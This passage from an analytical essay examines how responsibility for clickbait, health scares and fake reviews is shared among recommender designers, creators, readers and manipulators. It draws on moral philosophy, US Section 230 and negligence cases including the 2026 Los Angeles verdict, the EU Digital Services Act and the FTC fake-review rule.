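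The designer also chooses what the system should learn to do. Matthias's elevators minimize total waiting time, and a system with that aim will keep one person waiting for 30 minutes if this saves 40 others a minute each. A designer who dislikes that result can penalize long waits more heavily. On the imaginary platform from the first section, the ranker learned to give bait a weight of 2, but the designer chose to train it on clicks.

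Matthias objects that knowing how a system performs on average doesn't help, because it can't rule out a particular mistake. That is a fair point about the executive, but the complaint about a ranker concerns what thousands of creators make, so the average is the right thing to know. Designers can estimate it before launch by simulating how creators will respond, as Hron and colleagues did.

Some of the gap in responsibility remains. A ranker might learn to favor an odd turn of phrase for reasons nobody could have guessed, and creators might start repeating it. It would be unfair to blame the designer for the first month of this. Once someone at the company notices, though, leaving the ranker unchanged is a choice the designer can be blamed for.

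### "Someone else would have done it"

Creators also have excuses, one of which is that a single post makes no difference. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, Glover (1975) distinguishes the claim that my contribution is too small to matter from the claim that the same thing would happen without me. People often confuse the two.

Against the first, Glover imagines 100 bandits who raid a village where 100 people are eating lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's plate of 100 beans. Before the next raid some of them have moral doubts, so each bandit now takes one bean from every plate. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed nobody, yet the villagers have again lost all their food. Glover concludes, in what he calls the principle of divisibility, that when harm comes in degrees, a person who contributes a hundredth of it is responsible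 for that hundredth, even if nobody could notice it alone.

Clickbait often works like the beans. One teasing headline wastes only a few seconds, but a feed full of them wastes an evening, so the science writer can't treat her share of the harm as zero.

The second claim is harder to answer. Glover's example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons because another scientist would otherwise take it. Glover thinks asking "What if everyone did that?" doesn't help much, because a full description of the scientist's act includes the fact that someone else is ready to take the job. With that fact included, the question has the same answer as asking what happens if he alone does it.

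How true the excuse is for a creator depends on the ranker. On the imaginary platform, a creator who gives up bait drops from 5 units of exposure to 1. Suppose readers' attention is limited, so the other 4 units go to rivals' baited posts. Readers got no value from her baited posts. They now get a value of 1 from her remaining exposure and nothing from the rivals' posts. If the ranker had kept showing her posts as often as before, readers would have gained 5. The excuse is therefore four fifths true, because the ranker cut her exposure by four fifths.

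Glover thinks people who use this excuse overlook the side effects of refusing. The scientist could do more useful research instead, and his refusal might make colleagues think less of weapons work. Such effects can build on themselves, as when a party that loses votes looks hopeless and so loses more. A famous creator who gives up bait could lead others to do the same, but an unknown one probably couldn't.

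Using bait may also be unfair to other creators. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a summary of Glover's essay, recounts his contrast between a person who stops helping to push a car and a person who doesn't vote. Only the first makes more work for everyone else. Bait resembles the first case, because it takes attention away from creators who don't use it.

Glover judges acts by their consequences, so he would not call posting bait wrong if refusing changed nothing, side effects included. Parfit (1984) disagrees, arguing in *Reasons and Persons* that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. In one of Honoré's examples, two hunters independently shoot a third person at the same moment, and either shot would have killed. Most people judge that neither hunter can escape blame by pointing to the other,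 and Parfit's view explains why. On the same view, creators who all post bait at once can't escape blame by pointing to each other.

Designers use the same excuse when they say a rival platform would take their users if they stopped ranking by clicks. The excuse is weaker for designers because a large platform that changes its ranker changes the rewards for all its creators at once, and no rival can immediately replace all of those rewards.

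### "I had to, to earn a living"

Glover admits that side effects don't always decide the question. His hardest case is a scientist with little influence, a large family to support and almost no chance of other work. Many creators could describe themselves similarly.

Whether a producer's free choice relieves the designer depends partly on how incentives differ from coercion. The political theorist Ruth Grant argues that it is incomplete to see an incentive as an ordinary trade that either side may decline. In *Ethics and Incentives* (Grant, 2006), she treats incentives as a form of power and groups them with coercion and persuasion as ways of getting people to do what one wants. In *Strings Attached* (Grant, 2012), she extends the argument to schools and workplaces and asks, among other things, how incentives affect people's character. Being free to decline an incentive therefore doesn't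 make it legitimate.

In Grant's view, a creator who uses bait to raise an already good income is responding to an incentive. Nobody has coerced her, and she is responsible for what she posts. But the designer has used power over her and needs a better justification than her freedom to refuse.

An incentive can also become harder to refuse as other people accept it. On the imaginary platform, all posts get equal exposure when every creator is honest, but an honest post gets only a fifth as much as its rivals when everyone else uses bait. The bonus for bait then works as a penalty for refusing to use it. To a writer who depends on the platform for her rent, this may feel much like a threat, even though the designer hasn't made one.

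Hart and Honoré don't count an act as fully voluntary if the person was under duress, had no fair choice, or was in a predicament that the first person created. If the science writer had no other way to earn a living, the designer can't use her free choice as a defense, because the ranker took away the alternative. If she could have managed with a smaller audience, her choice was free, but the designer still induced it. The designer is therefore not relieved of responsibility, whether or not her excuse succeeds.

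Courts can set a high bar for calling a choice unfree. *Novus Actus and Beyond* criticizes Britain's House of Lords for treating an addict who injected himself as a prime example of free and informed action. By that standard, hardly any creator could argue that financial need made their choice unfree.

Even by a kinder standard, need excuses some acts more than others. A headline that withholds the main finding wastes a minute of the reader's time. But an invented health scare might lead someone to stop taking medicine, and the writer's need to pay rent doesn't justify that risk.

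### What readers know about a click

The reader also chose freely, and her click helped train the ranker to favor posts like the scare. Matthias says the maker of a learning machine passes part of the control to the machine's environment, which includes its users. But readers don't gain control in his sense, which requires knowledge.

In his account of ordinary machines, an operating manual tells people what a machine will do, so they accept responsibility for the results by using the machine. Readers get no such manual for a click, and they seldom know that opening an article may lead a model to show similar articles to strangers. Hart and Honoré also say that an act done without knowledge isn't fully voluntary. The reader freely chose to read something but made no informed choice about what the platform should reward, so the click doesn't relieve the designer of responsibility.

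Some users know more than others. Many of the music listeners Cen and colleagues studied said they steered their recommendations on real platforms, so they understood that their clicks affected what they were shown, though perhaps not what other people were shown. A reader who knows the scare is false and shares it anyway is closer in responsibility to the man who wrote it than to the curious reader.

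A platform could help readers make better-informed choices by explaining what their clicks do, but this would shift only a little responsibility to them, because one reader still couldn't change the ranker's weights. Published ranking code shifts more responsibility to creators, because they can learn from it part of how the ranker will treat their posts. A manipulator who has read the code can hardly claim that he didn't know what his posts would do.

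### Many hands

When this many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to say who is morally responsible for it. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. He was writing about governments, where many officials shape a policy. He prefers to ask whether each official helped cause the outcome and whether she acted willingly, and to judge her excuses on the same two points. People usually blame whoever is in charge or the whole group instead, and Thompson argues that both answers distort the idea of responsibility.

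Nissenbaum (1996) applied the problem of many hands to computing in *Accountability in a computerized society*. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) extends her analysis to machine learning. It lists many hands and the habit of blaming "bugs" among the four barriers to accountability she identified.

The problem arises inside a company as well as between a company and its creators. At Facebook, a data scientist proposed limits on resharing, but Mark Zuckerberg decided how far such changes would go. Thompson's questions have different answers for the data scientist and for Zuckerberg, and holding only "Facebook" responsible would hide that difference.

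Braham and van Hees also distinguish responsibility voids from fragmented responsibility. In a void, several people's actions lead to an outcome for which none of them is responsible. When responsibility is fragmented, people are responsible for different features of the outcome. Responsibility for the health scare is fragmented. Its inventor is responsible for the lie, and the designer is responsible for a ranker that spreads lies further than corrections if the lies get more clicks.

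Someone still has to fix the problem, and it need not be the person to blame. Honoré mentions a proposal by the legal scholar Richard Posner to place responsibility on whoever can avoid the loss most cheaply. For the general level of clickbait, that is nearly always the designer, who can best foresee the effects of a change and can make it for everyone. But the person who invented the health scare could have prevented that harm most easily, by not writing it.

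### Does this let manipulators off?

All of this seems to help the man who invented the scare. He can say that the platform paid him, that others do the same and that the company was in the best position to stop him. If holding designers responsible made people like him less responsible, that would be a serious reason not to do it.

He assumes that responsibility is a fixed amount, so that the more the designer bears, the less is left for him. The law often works differently. Honoré notes that an employer and an employee can both be responsible for harm the employee does, and that in most legal contexts a person who is only one cause of a harm can be responsible for all of it.

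Bazargan-Forward (2016), in *Accountability and Intervening Agency*, argues that a manipulator in this position may even have done an additional wrong. In his example, a construction worker carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight, and a vandal drives it and damages property. The worker is partly responsible, but that doesn't reduce the vandal's responsibility. The vandal has also wronged the worker by using his mistake for a purpose the worker rejects and making him liable for the damage.

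By the same reasoning, the man who invented the scare has wronged the designer as well as his readers, but only if the designer rejects what he did. A company can complain that he used its ranker against its will if it works to keep such stories out of its feed, but it has little to complain about if it sees the scares spreading, collects the advertising revenue and changes nothing.

The manipulator's intention also makes him responsible for more of the consequences. *Novus Actus and Beyond* explains that people usually answer only for consequences they could have foreseen, because an unforeseeable harm gives them no reason to act differently. Someone who intends a harm already has that reason. If the man wanted to start a panic, he is responsible for it even if it spread by a route he never imagined. The science writer only wanted people to read her article, so she is responsible for the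 time her headlines wasted, but not for a panic that nobody could have predicted from them.

Unlike blame, the cost of repairing a harm is a fixed sum, and somebody has to pay each part of it. A designer might pay most of it because it can afford to, but the manipulator would be no less to blame. Honoré also reports the philosopher Jeremy Waldron's objection that a moment's carelessness can leave a person with massive losses to pay for. A small platform that made one careless choice about its ranker could reasonably ask to limit what it owes, but it couldn't reasonably blame the creators for its own carelessness.

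## Where do courts and regulators place responsibility?

In the United States, Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act lets courts dismiss most claims against platforms over users' posts without considering whether the platform was careless. The law doesn't protect a platform's own conduct, and judges disagree about whether recommending a post counts as the platform's own conduct.

### Users' content and the platform's own conduct

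*M.P. v. Meta Platforms Inc* (2025), a ruling by the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, begins its history with a 1995 case against Prodigy, an early online service. A New York court treated Prodigy as the publisher of defamatory posts on its message boards because it screened and edited the boards. A distributor would have been liable only for posts it knew were defamatory. Companies therefore had a reason not to screen anything.

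In 1996, Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars anyone from treating a platform as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. But anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of information counts as its provider, so a platform that helps write a post can be liable for it.

A platform can also be liable for something other than speech. The Fourth Circuit had earlier refused to give Amazon immunity when a plaintiff sued it as the seller of a defective product. The claim concerned the product itself, not the other company's text about it that Amazon had published.

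### Is a recommendation the platform's own speech?

The Third Circuit's *Anderson v. TikTok, Inc.* (2024) concerns Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old who died after trying the "Blackout Challenge," in which people choke themselves until they pass out. According to her mother's complaint, TikTok's algorithm had put a video of the challenge on her For You page, and the company knew that other children had died the same way.

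A lower court dismissed the case under Section 230, and the Third Circuit revived it. It relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the Supreme Court had, a few weeks earlier, treated a platform's curated feed as the platform's own expression and given it free-speech protection. The Third Circuit reasoned that if the feed is TikTok's own speech, it isn't information provided by another. The judges had to assume the complaint was true, so they decided only that the suit could continue.

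The court said it might have ruled differently if Nylah had found the video by searching. It also didn't decide whether the ruling covers algorithms that respond only to users' behavior, because TikTok conceded that its own did more. The ranker on the imaginary platform from the first section might be such an algorithm, since it learns only from clicks. A designer who adds a preference for quality is making an editorial judgment, and under *Anderson* that could make the feed the platform's own speech. The platform might then face more lawsuits for using a better ranker, which is close to the problem Congress tried to solve after Prodigy.

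In August 2026, a federal judge in California refused to block a state law that restricts social media feeds for children. The judge told Meta, Google and TikTok that algorithms predicting what people will find interesting aren't protected speech, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*. If that is right, the companies lose a defense against regulation, but people suing them also lose the first step of the *Anderson* argument.

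The Fourth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion on immunity in *M.P. v. Meta*. Dylann Roof murdered nine people at a Black church in Charleston in 2015, and one victim's daughter sued Facebook, arguing that its algorithm helped radicalize him by promoting extremist posts because they drew engagement. The court held that Facebook was immune because arranging and sorting posts is part of publishing them. Newspaper editors are still publishers when they put the stories they expect to sell the paper at the top of the front page.

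The court added that the plaintiff would have lost even without Section 230. South Carolina law requires an injury to be a foreseeable result of the defendant's carelessness, and her complaint didn't explain how Facebook had radicalized Roof or connect his use of it to the murders. Judge Rushing, who dissented in part, agreed that Section 230 protects the sorting of posts but thought that recommending that someone join an extremist group is Facebook's own speech.

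The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Rejects Bid to Sue Meta Over Church Shooting* (2025). That ended the case but left the disagreement between courts unresolved. TikTok had already abandoned its own appeal to the Supreme Court in *Anderson*, as law professor Eric Goldman points out in *Section 230 Still Works in the Fourth Circuit (For Now)*. For now, a platform's immunity for its recommendations depends partly on which court hears the case.

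Judge Matey, who wrote separately in *Anderson*, would have given more weight to what TikTok knew. He thought Section 230 protects the company for hosting the videos, but not for distributing and recommending ones it knew could be harmful. His view comes closest to how we judged the designer's blame earlier, because it depends on what the company knew when it acted.

### Helping someone else do wrong

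A company can also be liable for helping someone else commit a wrong. The Supreme Court set a demanding standard for such liability in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). The family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an antiterrorism law. They argued that the companies' algorithms had recommended the group's content and that the companies had knowingly done too little to remove it.

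The Court unanimously rejected the claim. Aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrong, and the algorithms, as the parties described them, matched any kind of content with likely viewers. A company is normally not liable for aiding and abetting just because it knows wrongdoers use its service and fails to stop them. The Court decided a similar case against Google the same day and left the Section 230 question open in both (EPIC, *Supreme Court Avoids Major Section 230 Ruling*, 2023).

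A designer that knows its ranker leads people to make worse posts does more than stand by, because it supplies the reward. But aiding and abetting also requires someone to commit a legal wrong, so the theory doesn't apply if creators respond to the ranker with silly but lawful headlines. It fits better if a platform knowingly pays for fraud. The family in *Taamneh* alleged that Google had shared advertising revenue with the Islamic State, but they didn't state the amount or describe the videos.

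### The Los Angeles verdict

In the best-known recent case, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent on March 25, 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M., had used YouTube since she was six. She sued over the platforms' design rather than over posts. Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*, report that her lawyers focused on endless feeds, autoplay and notifications, which they said the companies had designed to hook children.

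The jury found that both companies knew their platforms were dangerous, or likely to be, when minors used them, and failed to warn adequately. It also found that their negligence was a substantial factor in her harm, which is easier to prove than that it was the only cause. Meta had pointed to her turbulent home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause.

She won $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. The jury put 70 percent of the responsibility on Meta and 30 percent on YouTube, so Meta's share is $4.2 million and Google's is $1.8 million (NY Daily Record, 2026). These percentages divide responsibility between the two companies; they don't mean that Instagram caused 70 percent of her depression, just as Shen's 90 percent didn't leave 10 percent for newspapers and readers.

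According to AEI's *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict Is Troubling*, the judge told jurors to consider only harm from the design or operation of the platform. They had to ignore the content K.G.M. had seen, and could not hold a company liable for allowing other people's content on its platform or for "recommending any third-party content" to her.

Meta argued that this separation was artificial, because the evidence repeatedly tied K.G.M.'s problems to what she had watched, and an endless feed only leads people to content. This is a serious objection, since people scroll to see content. But some harms depend much less than others on particular posts. A child who can't stop watching will lose sleep whether the videos are about makeup or trains. K.G.M.'s distress about her appearance is harder to separate from content. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social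 media harms trial* (2026) describes her testimony that she constantly compared herself with other people, though she also blamed beauty filters, which were part of the platform's design.

Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected Meta's argument and denied Meta and Google a new trial on June 9. She wrote that there was substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the plaintiff "regardless of any of the content found on that platform," as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). Massachusetts's highest court also held in 2026 that Section 230 doesn't bar claims about Instagram's design, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta*.

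Meta filed a notice of appeal on July 7, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). YouTube followed on July 13, and both companies were to submit their arguments later, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The appeals matter far beyond one plaintiff because, by The American Bazaar's count, there are more than 3,300 similar suits in California's state courts and about 2,400 in a federal court there.

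### What the verdict leaves open

The jury did not decide whether a designer is liable for content that creators made because the design rewarded it. Jurors could not consider which posts the platforms had recommended, so they had no reason to ask why people had made those posts. Autoplay works the same way whether or not creators are honest.

Suppose a reader stops taking her medicine because of an invented health scare and sues the platform whose ranker rewarded it. In the Fourth Circuit, Section 230 would probably block her claim because it objects to how the platform sorts posts. In the Third Circuit, Section 230 might not block the claim, but she would still have to prove negligence and causation.

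She could also argue that the designer was partly responsible for the scare's "development" because it rewarded people for writing such things. Courts have been unsympathetic to similar arguments. In *Jones v. Dirty World* (2014), the Sixth Circuit refused to treat a gossip site as the developer of defamatory posts just because it had encouraged them. A ranker that learns to favor clicks encourages defamation less directly than a site that asks for gossip.

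Causation would also be hard to prove. Suppose creators would invent 10 scares a year without a reward for clicks and 14 with it. If nothing distinguishes the four extra scares from the others, the chance that the reward led to the one she read is 4 in 14, or about 29 percent. Civil courts generally require more than 50 percent. The platform's records could easily show that the ranker put the scare in her feed, but that wouldn't prove that the reward led the writer to invent it. The company might also argue that the writer's free choice broke the causal connection, as Hart and Honoré's rule suggests.

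Internal records like those Facebook's staff kept could help her show that a company foresaw the general problem, but they are less useful for showing why a particular person wrote a particular story.

### Europe's duty to plan for what people do

A regulator with good evidence that a reward leads to four more scares a year can ask the platform to change the reward, without having to trace a particular scare to a ranker. The European Union's Digital Services Act takes roughly this approach for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

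These companies must assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They must consider harm to elections, public health, children and users' well-being, among other things. They must also examine how their recommender systems contribute to the risks, and how deliberate manipulation of the service, including by fake accounts, affects them. They must take reasonable and effective steps to reduce the risks, which can include changing the ranker. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover for failing to comply.

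The duty therefore covers other people's foreseeable responses. Designers can't defend themselves by saying that manipulators acted freely, because the duty includes planning for manipulators. One way to plan for them would be to simulate how creators respond to a ranker before it launches, as Hron and colleagues proposed.

In December 2024, after Romania annulled the first round of its presidential election, the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok under these rules over election risks. It said it would examine TikTok's recommender systems, especially the risk of coordinated manipulation by fake or automated accounts. Opening proceedings doesn't establish that TikTok broke the law.

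In February 2026, the Commission issued a preliminary finding against TikTok that concerns design more directly. It objected to the endless feed, autoplay, notifications and highly personalized recommendations, and said that TikTok had not adequately assessed how they could harm users. The Los Angeles case involved much the same features, but the Commission didn't have to show that they had made a particular person ill, and it could consider the recommender system, which the jury could not. TikTok rejected the finding, which is not a final decision.

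In October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram choose a feed that isn't based on profiling, and to stop switching them back to the default. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom brought the case.

This gives readers more control, but it may not improve what creators make. Suppose half the readers on the imaginary platform choose a newest-first feed. For creators, this is like halving the ranker's weight on clicks, which cuts quality and bait in the same proportion and leaves the reader's value at 0. A duty to offer another feed therefore doesn't replace a duty to examine what the main feed rewards.

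The Act also has weaknesses. Companies write their own risk assessments, though independent auditors check whether the companies comply. The term "systemic risk" is vague. It plainly covers a wave of health scares, but perhaps not headlines that waste a few minutes of each reader's time. Like Section 230, the Act generally protects a host from liability for illegal posts it doesn't know about.

### Penalties for the manipulator

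Other rules apply to producers directly. Since October 2024, a US Federal Trade Commission rule has barred businesses from creating, buying or selling fake reviews, including ones written by AI. Businesses also may not pay for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative. The rule also covers fake followers and views if the buyer knew or should have known they were fake and used them to exaggerate its influence for a commercial purpose. EU consumer law also bans fake reviews.

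The restaurant in Kleinberg and Raghavan's example, which pays people to write positive reviews, would break this rule. A knowing violation can cost more than $50,000, so if each review counts separately, 100 reviews could cost over $5 million. The rule doesn't apply to a site that merely hosts reviews. The law therefore penalizes the restaurant, even though its reason to cheat came from the site's ranking. Conferences similarly punished authors for hidden instructions to AI reviewers.

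That is fair to the restaurant, which knew what it was doing, but penalties alone may not stop it. Suppose a bought review earns $100 in profit and regulators catch one in 1,000. A $50,000 penalty then costs an average of $50 per review, so cheating is still profitable. If the site also removed 60 percent of bought reviews before anyone read them, the average profit before penalties would fall to $40, and cheating would lose money. The site can make the penalty effective by removing bought reviews, but the rule does not require it to try.

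### The same conduct under different rules

The table applies these rules to some of the examples above. The middle column assumes a very large platform operating in the EU.

| Conduct | US negligence claim against the platform | Digital Services Act | US fake review rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoplay keeps a child watching | Possible, if the Los Angeles verdict survives | Platform must assess and reduce the risk | Doesn't apply |
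| A creator invents a health scare because the ranker rewards it | Depends on the court, and causation is hard to prove | Platform must assess and reduce risks to public health | Doesn't apply |
| A restaurant buys praise | Section 230 is a strong defense | Platform must consider manipulation that adds to a systemic risk | Restaurant faces a penalty |
| A science writer leaves the main finding out of her headline | Very unlikely to succeed | Covered only if it forms part of a systemic risk | Doesn't apply |

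Negligence law can compensate an injured person, which is not the main purpose of the other two approaches. But it works best when one company's conduct directly injures one person, and adaptation usually spreads the harm across many producers and readers. The European duty suits that kind of harm better because it applies before anyone has proved an injury. But it also gives regulators more influence over what people see, so they should have to show that a change to a ranker is necessary, not merely that they dislike the posts the ranker promotes.

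These rules mostly do not cover the science writer's headlines. She should probably be exempt, because a law against withholding the point of an article would threaten a lot of ordinary journalism. It is less clear that the designer should be exempt too, since the designer could reduce such headlines across the whole platform without telling anyone what to write.
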